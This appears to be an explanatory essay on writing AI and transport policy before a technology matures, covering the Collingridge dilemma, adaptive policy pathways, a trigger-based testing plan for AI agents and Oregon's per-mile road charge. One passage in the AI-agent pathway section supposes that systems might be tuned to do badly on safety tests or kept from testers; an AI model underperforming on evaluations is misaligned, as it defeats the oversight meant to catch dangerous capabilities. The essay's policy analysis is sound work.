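# Designing AI policy instruments before the technology's shape is known

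## Why governments write rules before a technology settles

A policy instrument is a tool, such as a tax, licence, safety standard or ban, that a government uses to raise money or to change what people and firms do. Legislators normally write these instruments for existing activities that officials can count or inspect. Sometimes they have to write them while engineers are still working out what a technology will do, and before anyone knows who will use it or what harm it will cause. Governments faced this problem with railways and cars, and they face it now with artificial intelligence (AI).

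Early guesses about a technology's risks can be badly wrong. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation, recall in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review) that authorities in the first years of steam trains worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour. They neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

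Some policy instruments raise revenue. With a petrol tax, for example, drivers pay a little on every litre, and in the United States much of the money pays for roads. Economists call the thing a government taxes the tax base, which here is litres of fuel. Electric cars also wear down roads but use no petrol, so the tax base shrinks as they spread. Oregon has therefore spent two decades trying out a road usage charge, which drivers pay for each mile they drive.

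The other family permits, restricts or requires conduct. With a driving licence, for example, the state allows a person to drive and can withdraw the permission. Licensing rests on the assumption that every car has a human driver. Nevada's legislature had to drop that assumption in 2011, when it passed the first American state law on self-driving vehicles, which can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, without a human supervising. In both cases, earlier legislators had written laws that relied on a fact about the machine that was ceasing to be true.

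### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic statement of the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government could steer a technology cheaply early in its life, but nobody knows enough then about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, steering is slow and expensive. Writers on the subject call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Technology Liberation Front's 2018 blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* quotes Collingridge's shortest version of the first half, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

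*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's effects become clear only after it has become harder to control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once firms have built it into products, sold them in quantity and fitted other activities around them. By then, many people have a stake in keeping things as they are. The benefits also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable buyers, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. For example, millions of polluting cars were on American roads before regulators began to clean up their exhaust.

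Societies have controlled some technologies since 1980, which contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that in the following decades rich democracies cut many kinds of pollution and made flying extremely safe. Control came most easily where a new machine caused harm in a familiar way. A new engine still emits gases whose chemistry scientists understand, so a regulator can limit its emissions without knowing how the engine will develop. In aviation and nuclear power, control succeeded instead because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems and engineers could build in layers of protection.

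Technologies have been hardest to control when they cause harm in a newly discovered way, when the harm depends on how people respond to them, or when they are a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. AI arguably fits all three descriptions. The dilemma is therefore better understood as a tension that varies from case to case, and AI is probably one of the harder cases.

Collingridge also proposed remedies for the dilemma. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with them. The best known remedy is corrigibility, which means choosing policies and technologies whose mistakes people can find and reverse. Collingridge also advised keeping several technical options open and preferring systems whose performance suffers little from error. For instance, a power system of many small plants is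 easier to change than one that depends on a few very large stations.

### The pacing problem

Law also moves slowly, and lawyers call the resulting gap between law and technology the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, Gary Marchant blames a legal framework that assumes a static society. He also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed in recent decades while science has sped up.

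In one of Marchant's examples, which involves no exotic technology, the United States Congress required places with polluted air to meet an ozone standard and based the requirements on the standard in force at the time. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the original requirements unaltered would have been absurd. Congress knew the science would change, but it left the rest of the statute fixed.

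The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different solutions, although a Technology Liberation Front blog post treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem but still face the dilemma, because acting quickly would not help it decide what to put in the law. The two problems also make each other worse. In his introduction to the volume on pacing, Andrew Askland describes how a technology becomes "locked in" as other economic and technical systems come to depend on it. A legislature that takes ten years to act may find that the easier options are gone.

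A company may also respond to a rule by redesigning its product to escape a definition, or a public backlash may undo the policy. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists such reactions among the distinctive features of emerging technologies, along with scarce information, repeated change and the possibility of extreme outcomes. Some of the information legislators need therefore does not exist until the rule is in force.

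### Risk and deep uncertainty

Not knowing the future is normal in government, and most of the time there are good methods for coping with it. Take a motor insurer. It cannot say which customers will crash next year, but it may know that about 5 in every 100 will make a claim and that the average claim is £4,000. The expected cost per customer is 0.05 × £4,000, or £200, and the insurer sets its price a little above that. This is ordinary risk. The general method is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total:

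expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk of this kind from uncertainty, where nobody can put sensible numbers on the unknowns. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, extended the idea to deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities, and how to value the outcomes. In the formula, the list of outcomes may be incomplete, the p's may be guesswork, or the v's may be in dispute. Any one of these is enough to stop the calculation or make its answer depend on who does it.

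Lempert and colleagues argue that a policy tuned to the best available forecast is then a poor choice, because it can fail badly when the forecast is wrong. They look for robust policies, which do reasonably well across a wide range of futures even if they are best in none. To show how, they tested environmental policies in a computer model of the world's economy and environment through the twenty-first century, under a great many assumptions. The most robust policy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted its measures every year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed within a limit. The model was simplified and the team offered no advice on real environmental policy, so the exercise shows how to search for a robust policy but is weak evidence about any particular one. Its general finding, that robust policies often change as information comes in, underlies much later work on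 adaptive design, which means writing an instrument so that it can change in planned ways as evidence arrives.

### Why AI's shape is unknown in late 2026

AI in 2026 meets each part of that definition, including speed. The research group METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, which it calls the system's "time horizon". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a horizon that doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

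Even people who knew about that trend had trouble keeping up with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best system had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The measure was also nearing its limit. On the same day, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks.

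The long-range forecasts are much further apart. Experts in the same survey estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert's middle date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance each of 2039 or earlier and 2065 or later. A law written in 2026 might have to cover such a system within thirteen years, or none might exist in its drafters' lifetimes.

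The panel also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier developments. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. That leaves about 30% for smaller impacts, such as one comparable to credit cards.

In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to review, considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy might slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research might accelerate it. The report's term "evidence dilemma" is a modern name for Collingridge's problem. Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed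 to serious harm.

Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would leave its effects on the economy uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and other experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Daron Acemoglu's projection with Anton Korinek's scenarios. Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. In Korinek's scenarios, national income grows by up to 18% a year, which would double an economy in a little over four years. The gap between these figures is an imprecise measure of disagreement, because one is a projection, the other is the top of a set of scenarios, and they measure different things. Still,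 it is wide enough that a finance ministry could not tell whether a tax on AI's profits would raise very little or a large part of the budget.

People also disagree about values. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining for workers, while the general public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Some of that difference may come from different expectations about the economy, but some probably comes from different views of what a government owes people whose jobs have disappeared, which no forecast will resolve.

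### Devices for changing a rule later

Legislators have developed several ways to introduce a policy instrument before the facts are known and change it afterwards. A pilot is a limited trial that a government runs to learn whether a policy works before extending it. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test products under temporarily adapted rules. A staged permit widens an operator's permission in steps as the operator meets set conditions.

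Other devices work on the text or timing of the law itself. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A delayed-start clause, or sunrise clause, keeps a law from taking effect until a set date or until a condition is met. A signpost is an indicator that officials watch to see whether a policy's assumptions still hold, and a trigger is the value of that indicator at which a prepared change in policy takes effect. If a city agreed to double its charge on empty taxis once they made up a third of traffic, their share of traffic would be the signpost and one third would be the trigger.

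These devices differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A law with a sunset clause expires, while one with a delayed-start clause tied to a date comes into force. A trigger can change a tax rate without another vote, and a pilot ends unless someone follows it up, however good its results. Legislatures are slow, which is how the pacing problem arose, so the default can matter as much as the content of the rule.

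### Why transport is a useful comparison

Transport is one of the few fields where governments have used both revenue and permission instruments on a technology that was still changing. Oregon set up a task force in 2001 to find a replacement for its fuel tax, and Nevada passed its law on self-driving vehicles in 2011. That gives about 25 years of results for revenue and 15 for permission. Since then, legislators have let some laws lapse and rewritten others, and the cars have gone from prototypes to paid taxi services, so early expectations can be compared with what happened.

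The comparison with self-driving cars has limits. The mile stayed the same as the cars developed, and a state can tie each vehicle to a number plate and an owner. AI has no unit as settled as the mile, and anyone with a copy of a model's files can run it far from the firm that made it. Crashes are also a familiar harm, the kind regulators have handled best, and police and insurers were counting them long before computers drove cars. A policy instrument that worked on the roads had these advantages, so it may not work as well for AI. An instrument that failed on the roads, where measurement was much easier, is a doubtful choice for AI.

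## Acting now, waiting, or acting in stages

A government facing a new technology can pass a rule now, wait until it knows more, or take a small step and prepare the next one. The right choice depends mostly on how likely the harm is and whether a needless rule or a missing one would be easier to correct.

### A two-period example

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule for a new product. The rule would prevent all harm from the product in each of two periods. It would also cost society 10 per period, partly in paperwork and partly in useful products that firms no longer sell. With probability p the product is harmful and, without the rule, would do harm worth 30 per period. Otherwise it is harmless. Nobody knows at the start whether the product is harmful, but everyone finds out at the end of period one.

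If the legislature waits and the product is harmless, nobody pays anything. If the product is harmful, society suffers 30 in harm in period one and then pays 10 for the rule in period two. A permanent rule costs 20 either way. A repealable rule costs 10 in period one and another 10 only if the product proves harmful.

| Choice | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
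| Wait | 0 | 40 | 40p |
| Permanent rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repealable rule | 10 | 20 | 10 + 10p |

If p is the probability of harm, a permanent rule has a lower expected cost than waiting when 20 is less than 40p, which means p is above 1/2. A repealable rule has a lower expected cost than waiting when 10 + 10p is less than 40p, which means p is above 1/3. At a 40% chance of harm, the expected cost is 16 for waiting, 20 for a permanent rule and 14 for a repealable rule. The legislature should then act if it trusts itself to repeal a needless rule, and otherwise wait.

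When repeal is easy, the legislature ends up with a rule in period two if the product is harmful and no rule if it is harmless, whether it acted early or waited. The two options differ only in period one, when acting early has a certain cost of 10 and waiting has an expected harm of 30p. Acting early is therefore better when p is greater than 10/30, or 1/3. In general, it is better when p is greater than the cost of the rule divided by the size of the harm.

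Some harms continue once they begin. A chemical that has reached the groundwater stays there, and nobody can recall a computer file that thousands of people have copied. If a rule in period two would come too late to stop the harm, the expected loss from waiting is 60p. Adopting a repealable rule now is then better than waiting whenever p is above 1/5, and even a permanent rule is better than waiting when p is above 1/3.

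Under deep uncertainty nobody can supply p, the probability of harm. The example is still useful because the legislature only has to know whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose two experts put p at 25% and 40%. If the harm can be stopped later, they would disagree about adopting a repealable rule. If it cannot, both should favour the rule, without having to agree on p.

### When a rule blocks the evidence

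The analysis so far assumes that the truth comes out at the end of period one whatever the legislature does. In practice, people often learn what a technology does by using it. If a rule stops all use, the legislature knows no more at the start of period two than it did at the start of period one. It then has no new reason to repeal the rule, so the power to repeal has no value and the threshold goes back up to 1/2.

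Self-driving cars are a severe case of this problem. Marchau, Walker and Meurs (2017), writing about self-driving taxis in *Adaptieve planning voor duurzame steden*, cite an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that the cars would have to travel at least hundreds of millions of kilometres, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to show that they reliably prevent casualties. Deaths are so rare per kilometre driven that a few test cars provide almost no evidence of how often they occur. A government that kept the cars off the road until someone had proved them safe might never allow them.

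A legislature can also allow limited use. Suppose it allows a tenth of normal use in period one, and that both the cost of the rule and the harm shrink in proportion. The rule then costs 9, and the expected harm is 3p. If that tenth is enough to reveal the truth, the expected cost in period two is 10p, for a total of 9 + 13p. This is lower than the expected cost of waiting when p is above 1/3. It is also lower than the cost of a full ban that reveals nothing, which is 20, until p reaches about 85%.

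The weak point is the assumption that a tenth of the use is enough to show how harmful the technology is. This is reasonable for frequent harms, such as minor collisions or wrong bills, but doubtful for rare ones. Some effects, such as traffic jams caused by thousands of extra taxis, appear only at full scale.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a similar result with a far more general model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They consider a technology that raises productivity in many sectors and carries risks of misuse that society learns about over time. In their model, the best path of adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, much like adoption under a staged permit that widens as evidence comes in. The result is theoretical and does not establish how slow the start should be.

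### The case for waiting

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly on AI than by delaying too long, mainly because statutes are rarely repealed. Once a statute is in force, firms rebuild their business around it, a compliance industry comes to depend on it, and inertia keeps it in place even if it is badly designed. In the example, a rule that a legislature could repeal in theory is permanent in practice, so the threshold for acting is 1/2. They add that early rules cut short the period in which people learn what the technology does. For the same reasons, they criticise AI laws that impose duties on developers once the computation used to train a model passes a certain amount, which they expect many more models to do than intended.

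Two of Dickinson and Frazier's cases come from outside AI. American federal agencies write environmental impact statements that may cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, although government auditors found little information on the costs and benefits of the analyses. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers spread potentially toxic flame retardants through homes across the country before people understood the health effects. These cases show that a poor rule can last and spread beyond the place that passed it. They don't show how often that happens, because Dickinson and Frazier chose them as illustrations and don't compare them with harms that grew while a legislature waited.

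Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, agree that rules tend to outlive the evidence for them, because consensus is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability to revision. They conclude instead that regulators should gather evidence and adjust a rule throughout its life, and should also work on how they learn.

Inertia affects waiting as well. A legislature that struggles to repeal a needless rule may also struggle to pass a needed one. Suppose it corrects either kind of mistake only with probability r. Early action then costs 20 − 10r(1 − p) on average, and waiting costs 60p − 20rp. When the two are set equal, r cancels out, so early action has the lower average cost when p is above 1/3, whatever the value of r. Dickinson and Frazier's argument therefore depends on legislatures being worse at repealing rules than at passing them. That may be true, since a compliance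 industry will lobby to keep its rule. But firms and customers who have come to depend on an unregulated product will also lobby against regulating it, and Collingridge thought their resistance was the central problem.

Dickinson and Frazier would rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, to govern AI while legislators wait. If a company keeps publishing chatbot statements about someone that it knows are false, a court can apply ordinary defamation law. If an autonomous machine injures a person, the court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Judges can apply a standard such as reasonable care to facts that no drafter foresaw, and lawsuits bring those facts to light. This is a good argument even where repeal is easy. If the fear of being sued cuts the harm in the example from 30 to 20, a repealable rule is worth adopting only when p is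 above 1/2.

Lawsuits work best when there is an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. They do little about harm that is spread thinly over millions of people or that nobody can trace to one system. They also deter a company only up to what it owns, so a firm worth £1 billion has no more to lose from a £100 billion disaster than from a £1 billion one. Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have long coped with complicated products such as medicines and aircraft. But makers of those products also need approval from a government agency before they sell them, so their record is evidence for lawsuits and prior approval combined.

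Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for new and systemic risks, with sunset, delayed-start and review clauses, although they doubt that American legislators have the patience for them. Their disagreement with supporters of early rules is therefore narrower than it looks, and concerns how many of AI's risks are new and systemic and whether anyone would notice those risks in time.

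### Extreme outcomes and the burden of proof

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends nearly the opposite default, which is to regulate emerging technologies adaptively from the outset, with periodic reviews and repeated updates. It compares a regulation to a technology, since both bring harms as well as benefits.

Each of the four features that the paper attributes to emerging technologies changes the two-period example. Because information is scarce, nobody can say what p is. Because the technology keeps changing, an answer from period one may be out of date in period two. Firms also react to rules, and if they avoid a third of the rule's effect, a repealable rule is worthwhile only when p is above 1/2, instead of 1/3. For such cases the paper recommends that regulators try to prevent harm and also help people cope with any harm that still occurs.

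Extreme outcomes matter most. If the harm is 3,000 instead of 30, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1 in 300, or to about 1 in 600 if the harm cannot be stopped later. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a new technology. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, they will disagree about the rule, and no data will settle the disagreement before the event. This is a good reason to handle extremes separately, as the paper advises. Officials first specify the extreme outcome, then work through scenarios so that they can imagine it before it happens. Kolt (2024), in an article on AI in the Washington University Law Review, points to the COVID-19 pandemic as proof of how damaging it is to overlook such events.

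The extreme outcome can also be good. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a rule suppresses something worth 200 per period, the rule's expected cost rises from 10 to 30, so preventing an ordinary harm of 30 can never produce a net gain. The argument from extremes therefore favours early rules only where the possible disaster is larger, or harder to reverse, than the possible loss. A disaster is often harder to reverse, since a delayed benefit usually still arrives, though patients who die waiting for a delayed medicine never benefit from it.

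Requiring firm evidence of harm before making any rule is itself a policy. In the example, a legislature that acts only when it is 95% sure of harm is behaving as if the rule cost 28.5 per period, almost as much as the harm itself. That figure might be defensible, but it reflects a judgement about whose losses count, and that judgement needs a defence. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policymaking for the Sustainable City*, Walker and Marchau (2016) describe transport officials' prevailing attitude to self-driving taxis as "wait and see", which leaves market forces to determine the outcome. They think this could slow the taxis' adoption and also fail to advance the city's own goals. If the possible harm is extreme, firm evidence may not arrive until the disaster has happened.

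A government that waits can still prepare. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues for extraordinary efforts to keep a government's options open before transformative AI arrives. It is written for readers who already think such AI is possible, and does not argue that point. The example gives a rough idea of what preparation is worth. If an unprepared legislature has only an even chance of getting a needed rule in place by period two, waiting costs 50p. If spending 2 in period one on trained staff and draft rules guaranteed the rule would be in place by then, the cost would be 40p + 2, which is lower than 50p when p is above 1/5.

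### Planning for many futures

Real decisions involve more than two periods and one unknown. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) describes four ways to plan under deep uncertainty. A government can prepare for the worst case, make sure it can recover quickly from whatever happens, choose a fixed plan that copes with as many futures as possible, or choose a plan that changes as conditions change. Preparing for the worst case is expensive and may still leave the government unprepared for a surprise. A fixed plan works best when planners can at least list the plausible futures.

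Robust decision making is a method for finding weak points in a plan without relying on a forecast. Lempert's search through thousands of simulated futures, described earlier, is an example. A 2013 review of planning methods, also called *Adapt or Perish*, divides the method into five steps. Analysts list the uncertainties, the policy options and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects actions to results. They run one candidate policy through a large set of scenarios, look for the combinations of conditions in which it fails, and add measures to protect it against them. Finally, they compare the candidates and choose the most robust. In the two-period example, analysts would test the repealable rule with every value of p, harms from 10 to 3,000 and a range of chances of repeal, and note where it does much worse than the alternatives. The list of conditions in which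 a policy fails is often the most useful result, because officials then know what to watch.

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways adds the order and timing of decisions. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed the method from two earlier ones and illustrated its ten steps with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for large parts of the Netherlands.

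The planners begin with measurable objectives. For the lake, success meant no floods for a hundred years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature. They then compare these targets with what would happen under present policy in several possible futures. By 2100 the sea might rise by 35 to 85 centimetres, and the Dutch population might fall from 16 million to 12 million or grow to 24 million.

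Planners then list possible actions and estimate when each would reach its tipping point, where it no longer meets the objectives. That date is the action's sell-by date. Planners may know the tipping point quite well, for example how much water a reservoir can hold, while the sell-by date varies from one future to another. This is useful under deep uncertainty because a team can agree on what would make a plan fail without agreeing on when. Haasnoot and colleagues judged that existing policy would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about 10. Raising the lake level by 0.1 metres in spring would suffice until 2050 to 2060, and raising it by 0.6 metres until 2070 to 2090. A rise of 1.1 metres would last beyond 2100, but at high cost and with serious damage to nature.

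The planners can draw the sequences as a map like a metro plan, where each action is a line, each tipping point is a terminus, and transfer stations lead to the actions that could follow. People with different values prefer different routes. In the Dutch case, someone who trusts government would raise the lake's water level, someone who puts nature first would change crops and land use, and someone who trusts markets would rely on new technology. All of them could accept more efficient water use as a first step, so the government could begin without resolving their disagreement.

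The last steps turn the map into a plan, which the government carries out and monitors. The plan lists actions to take now, including those that keep later options open, and what to watch. For instance, limiting building outside the dikes would keep it possible to raise the lake decades later. Planners also choose signposts and triggers. The area of farmland and the crops on it are a good signpost for water demand because they change slowly and officials can count them easily. Peak river flows are a poor one because they vary so much from year to year that a real trend could stay hidden for decades.

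A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because most actions take time. If a dike stops meeting its standard once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea is rising 1 centimetre a year and the building work takes 20 years, the trigger can be no higher than 30 centimetres.

The IJsselmeer plan was a simplified illustration that relied on expert judgement, because no model of the delta was fast enough for the full analysis. Later modelling put the sell-by date of existing policy at about 50 years instead of 30, so even a careful estimate can change a lot. The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which plans flood protection and water supply, included the case in its guidance, but planners' interest doesn't prove that the plans turn out better. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a planning method in the short term.

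### Self-driving taxis in Amsterdam

Marchau and colleagues applied a similar method to self-driving vehicles, which were barely in use at the time. They imagined advising the city government of Amsterdam, which wanted less congestion, safer streets and more space. They had good reason to distrust forecasts. One study suggested that 9,000 self-driving taxis could do the work of New York's 13,000 cabs, cutting the average wait from five minutes to 36 seconds and the cost per trip from about $7.80 to $1. Boston Consulting Group estimated that if self-driving vehicles were allowed on Amsterdam's main roads or throughout the city, car traffic would double, partly because people would give up trams and bicycles.

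The basic plan was for the city to begin with an app-based taxi service in which the car drives itself and a trained driver takes over when the system alerts them. The service could start as a small, closely monitored pilot in one part of the city. For each way the plan might fail or do better than expected, the team set out something to do at once, something to watch, and a response to prepare.

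To prepare for technical failure, the city would arrange insurance and set up a safety board at the start. A failure would lead to an investigation, and a major accident would lead to a review of the entire plan. To prepare for a technical breakthrough, the city would draft the legal changes in advance and open talks with taxi drivers about compensation for lost jobs. If full automation then became possible, it could upgrade the fleet with the changes already drafted and the talks already begun. If too few people used the taxis, the operator would extend the service to new groups of passengers or neighbouring areas. If the taxis worked against the city's transport goals, the city might raise fares for unnecessary trips.

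The plan is much stronger on signposts than on triggers. It refers to a "critical" level of demand or a level that the city has fixed in advance, but gives no numbers, so a city that adopted it would still face the hardest argument, over what those numbers should be. An earlier paper by Marchau, Walker and van Duin, *An Adaptive Approach to Implementing Innovative Urban Transport Solutions*, suggests a way to set one. It discusses devices that warn speeding drivers. Dutch tests indicated that deaths could fall by 34% on roads with limits of 30 and 50 kilometres an hour if 60% of vehicles carried such a device. If the goal is that reduction, 60% is a natural benchmark, and officials can prepare corrective measures in case take-up stays well below it.

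### A pathway for AI agents

The same steps can produce a pathway for AI. One risk is that an AI agent (a system that carries out long computer tasks by itself) might become able to run a damaging cyberattack on a water company without human help. The objective is that no developer releases such an agent until independent testers have checked its safeguards.

A possible signpost is the time horizon of the best AI system on cyberattack tasks at 80% reliability, which a public testing body would measure in hours of expert human work. Suppose security specialists judge that the attack would take a skilled person a working month, or 160 hours. That is the tipping point, beyond which light rules no longer meet the objective. Suppose also that a system of compulsory testing takes 14 months to set up. The trigger then depends on how fast the horizon is growing:

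trigger = tipping point ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, the pace METR measured up to 2025, it will double twice while the government prepares, so the trigger should be 40 hours. If it doubles every three and a half months, it will double four times, so the trigger should be 10 hours.

If the cyberattack tests became unreliable above 16 hours, as METR's did, officials could not tell whether the best system had reached the 40-hour trigger. To avoid this, they would have to pay for longer tests well in advance, or set the trigger at 10 hours and accept a higher chance of acting too early.

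The pathway could then begin with the government funding the testers and requiring developers to report serious incidents, which costs little if the danger never comes. When the horizon reaches 10 hours, preparations for compulsory testing begin, and 14 months later developers may not release an agent above a set capability without a test. If the testers find that safeguards keep failing, developers need permission for each release. If the horizon has not grown for two years, the testing duty ends. Without that last branch, the pathway could only become stricter, and Dickinson and Frazier's complaint would be fair.

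Developers would probably react, perhaps by keeping their most capable systems away from the testers or tuning them to do badly on the test. The testing body would therefore need access to unreleased systems. Water companies should improve their defences in the meantime, because that reduces the damage if the trigger comes too late.

### What the method needs from politics

Adaptive planning needs indicators that the parties agree on before they know whom the results will favour. Haasnoot and colleagues found that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep targets vague, which makes it hard to tell how well an action works. They suggest comparing the effects of several numerical targets, which may help people discuss which one to adopt. Dutch water planners had legal standards for the yearly chance of a flood. AI has few targets of that kind, and a promise to keep AI "safe" is too vague to define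 a tipping point.

It also needs monitoring that continues for years when nothing seems to be happening. Marchau and colleagues concede that this monitoring can be complicated and expensive, and that an adaptive plan may cost more overall if the city never needs any of its prepared responses. A programme that has produced no action is also vulnerable when a finance minister is looking for savings. As a result, practice has lagged behind theory. In *Operationalizing adaptive policymaking*, van der Pas, Walker and colleagues observed that adaptive policymaking was "still considered a theoretical approach" more than ten years after researchers proposed it in 2001, despite many published examples. Water planners have gone furthest, with adaptive plans for the Thames Estuary and the Rhine delta.

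Someone must have the authority to act when an indicator reaches its trigger. If the trigger only starts a new debate in the legislature, the prepared response may arrive as late as an unprepared one. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may be unwilling to bind themselves in advance, and Dickinson and Frazier add that a legislator who revises a law can appear to be backtracking.

As a partial remedy, Reuel and Undheim (2024) suggest in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that governments set up standing internal committees that include outside experts, and that the first AI law include a shorter procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations. They warn that quick revisions may be shallow or leave loopholes, that businesses may not know what to plan for, and that the industry may steer the process, since it holds most of the expertise. Published triggers and regular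 review dates help businesses plan, because they can see in advance what would change the rule, but these measures do less to limit industry influence. A developer that supplies the measurements can affect when its own duties begin, so the testing body needs its own staff and budget and a legal right to inspect.

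## Charging drivers by the mile, from Oregon's pilots to a mandate

Oregon's legislature started looking for a replacement for the fuel tax in 2001, about nine years before carmakers began selling electric cars in large numbers. The state did roughly what adaptive planners recommend. It compared the options, ran two pilots, opened a voluntary programme and only then made a per-mile charge compulsory, from July 2027. The process will have taken 26 years by then, and the state still doesn't know how many drivers will evade the charge or how people will react to their first bills.

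### Why a fuel tax shrinks

Oregon introduced the first American fuel tax in 1919, at one cent a gallon (a US gallon is about 3.8 litres). It was a rough way to charge people for using the roads, since those who drove further bought more fuel. What a driver pays for each mile is:

tax per mile = tax per gallon ÷ miles per gallon

At Oregon's current fuel tax of 40 cents a gallon, the driver of a 20-mile-per-gallon car pays 2 cents a mile, the driver of a 40-mile-per-gallon car pays 1 cent, and the driver of an electric car pays nothing, though all three use the road equally.

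Inflation also reduces what the tax can buy. If the price of asphalt and labour rises by 25% and the tax stays at 40 cents, the driver's 2 cents pays for what 1.6 cents used to buy. Oregon does not adjust its fuel tax for inflation, and Congress has left the federal fuel tax at the same rate for decades.

In *Evaluating Federal Electric Vehicle Fee Equity and Highway Trust Fund Revenue*, Nelson and Rowangould (2026) used registration and mileage records for every vehicle in Vermont to study the federal fuel tax. They concluded that its revenue has fallen far more because of inflation than because of electric cars. They also found that 80% of Vermont's petrol and diesel owners pay less federal fuel tax than the flat $130 a year that Congress has proposed charging for an electric car. Vermont is one small state, and Oregon has raised its own fuel tax several times, so the balance of causes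 may differ there. The inflation finding still matters for any replacement, because charging by the mile addresses only the revenue lost to efficient and electric cars, and a charge of 2 cents a mile loses value to inflation just as a fuel tax does.

Oregon's fuel tax revenue held up for longer than officials expected. *Oregon's Road Usage Charge* (Jones and Bock, 2017), a report by the managers of the state's voluntary programme, forecast that it would start to fall in 2020. Later in 2017 the legislature passed a law raising the tax from 30 to 40 cents in four steps, the last in January 2024, which probably postponed the fall. *As predicted, ODOT sees drop in gas tax revenue* (Lerten, 2026) reported a drop of 2.2% in the first nine months of 2026. High fuel prices caused part of the drop, so some of the revenue may return. *Total State Highway Fund revenue drops* (Oregon Department of Transportation,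 2026) reported that the fund that pays for the state's roads took in $32 million less over the same months, and that the department's projected gap for 2027 to 2029 had widened to $240 million.

### How a road usage charge works

A petrol pump measures gallons, so a state that wants to charge for miles needs another meter. A small device can plug into the car's diagnostic port and send in the mileage, but it can leave out miles driven in other states only if it uses GPS. A phone app or the car's own data connection can do the same job. The simplest method is to read the odometer once a year. An odometer doesn't record where the car has been, which protects privacy but prevents the state from exempting any of the miles.

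In Oregon, private firms run the accounts. A driver signs up with one, reports mileage through it and receives a monthly bill. Fuel tax counts toward the mileage charge. If the owner of a hybrid that gets 50 miles to the gallon drives 1,000 miles in a month, the charge is $20. The owner has already paid $8 in fuel tax on 20 gallons, so the bill is $12.

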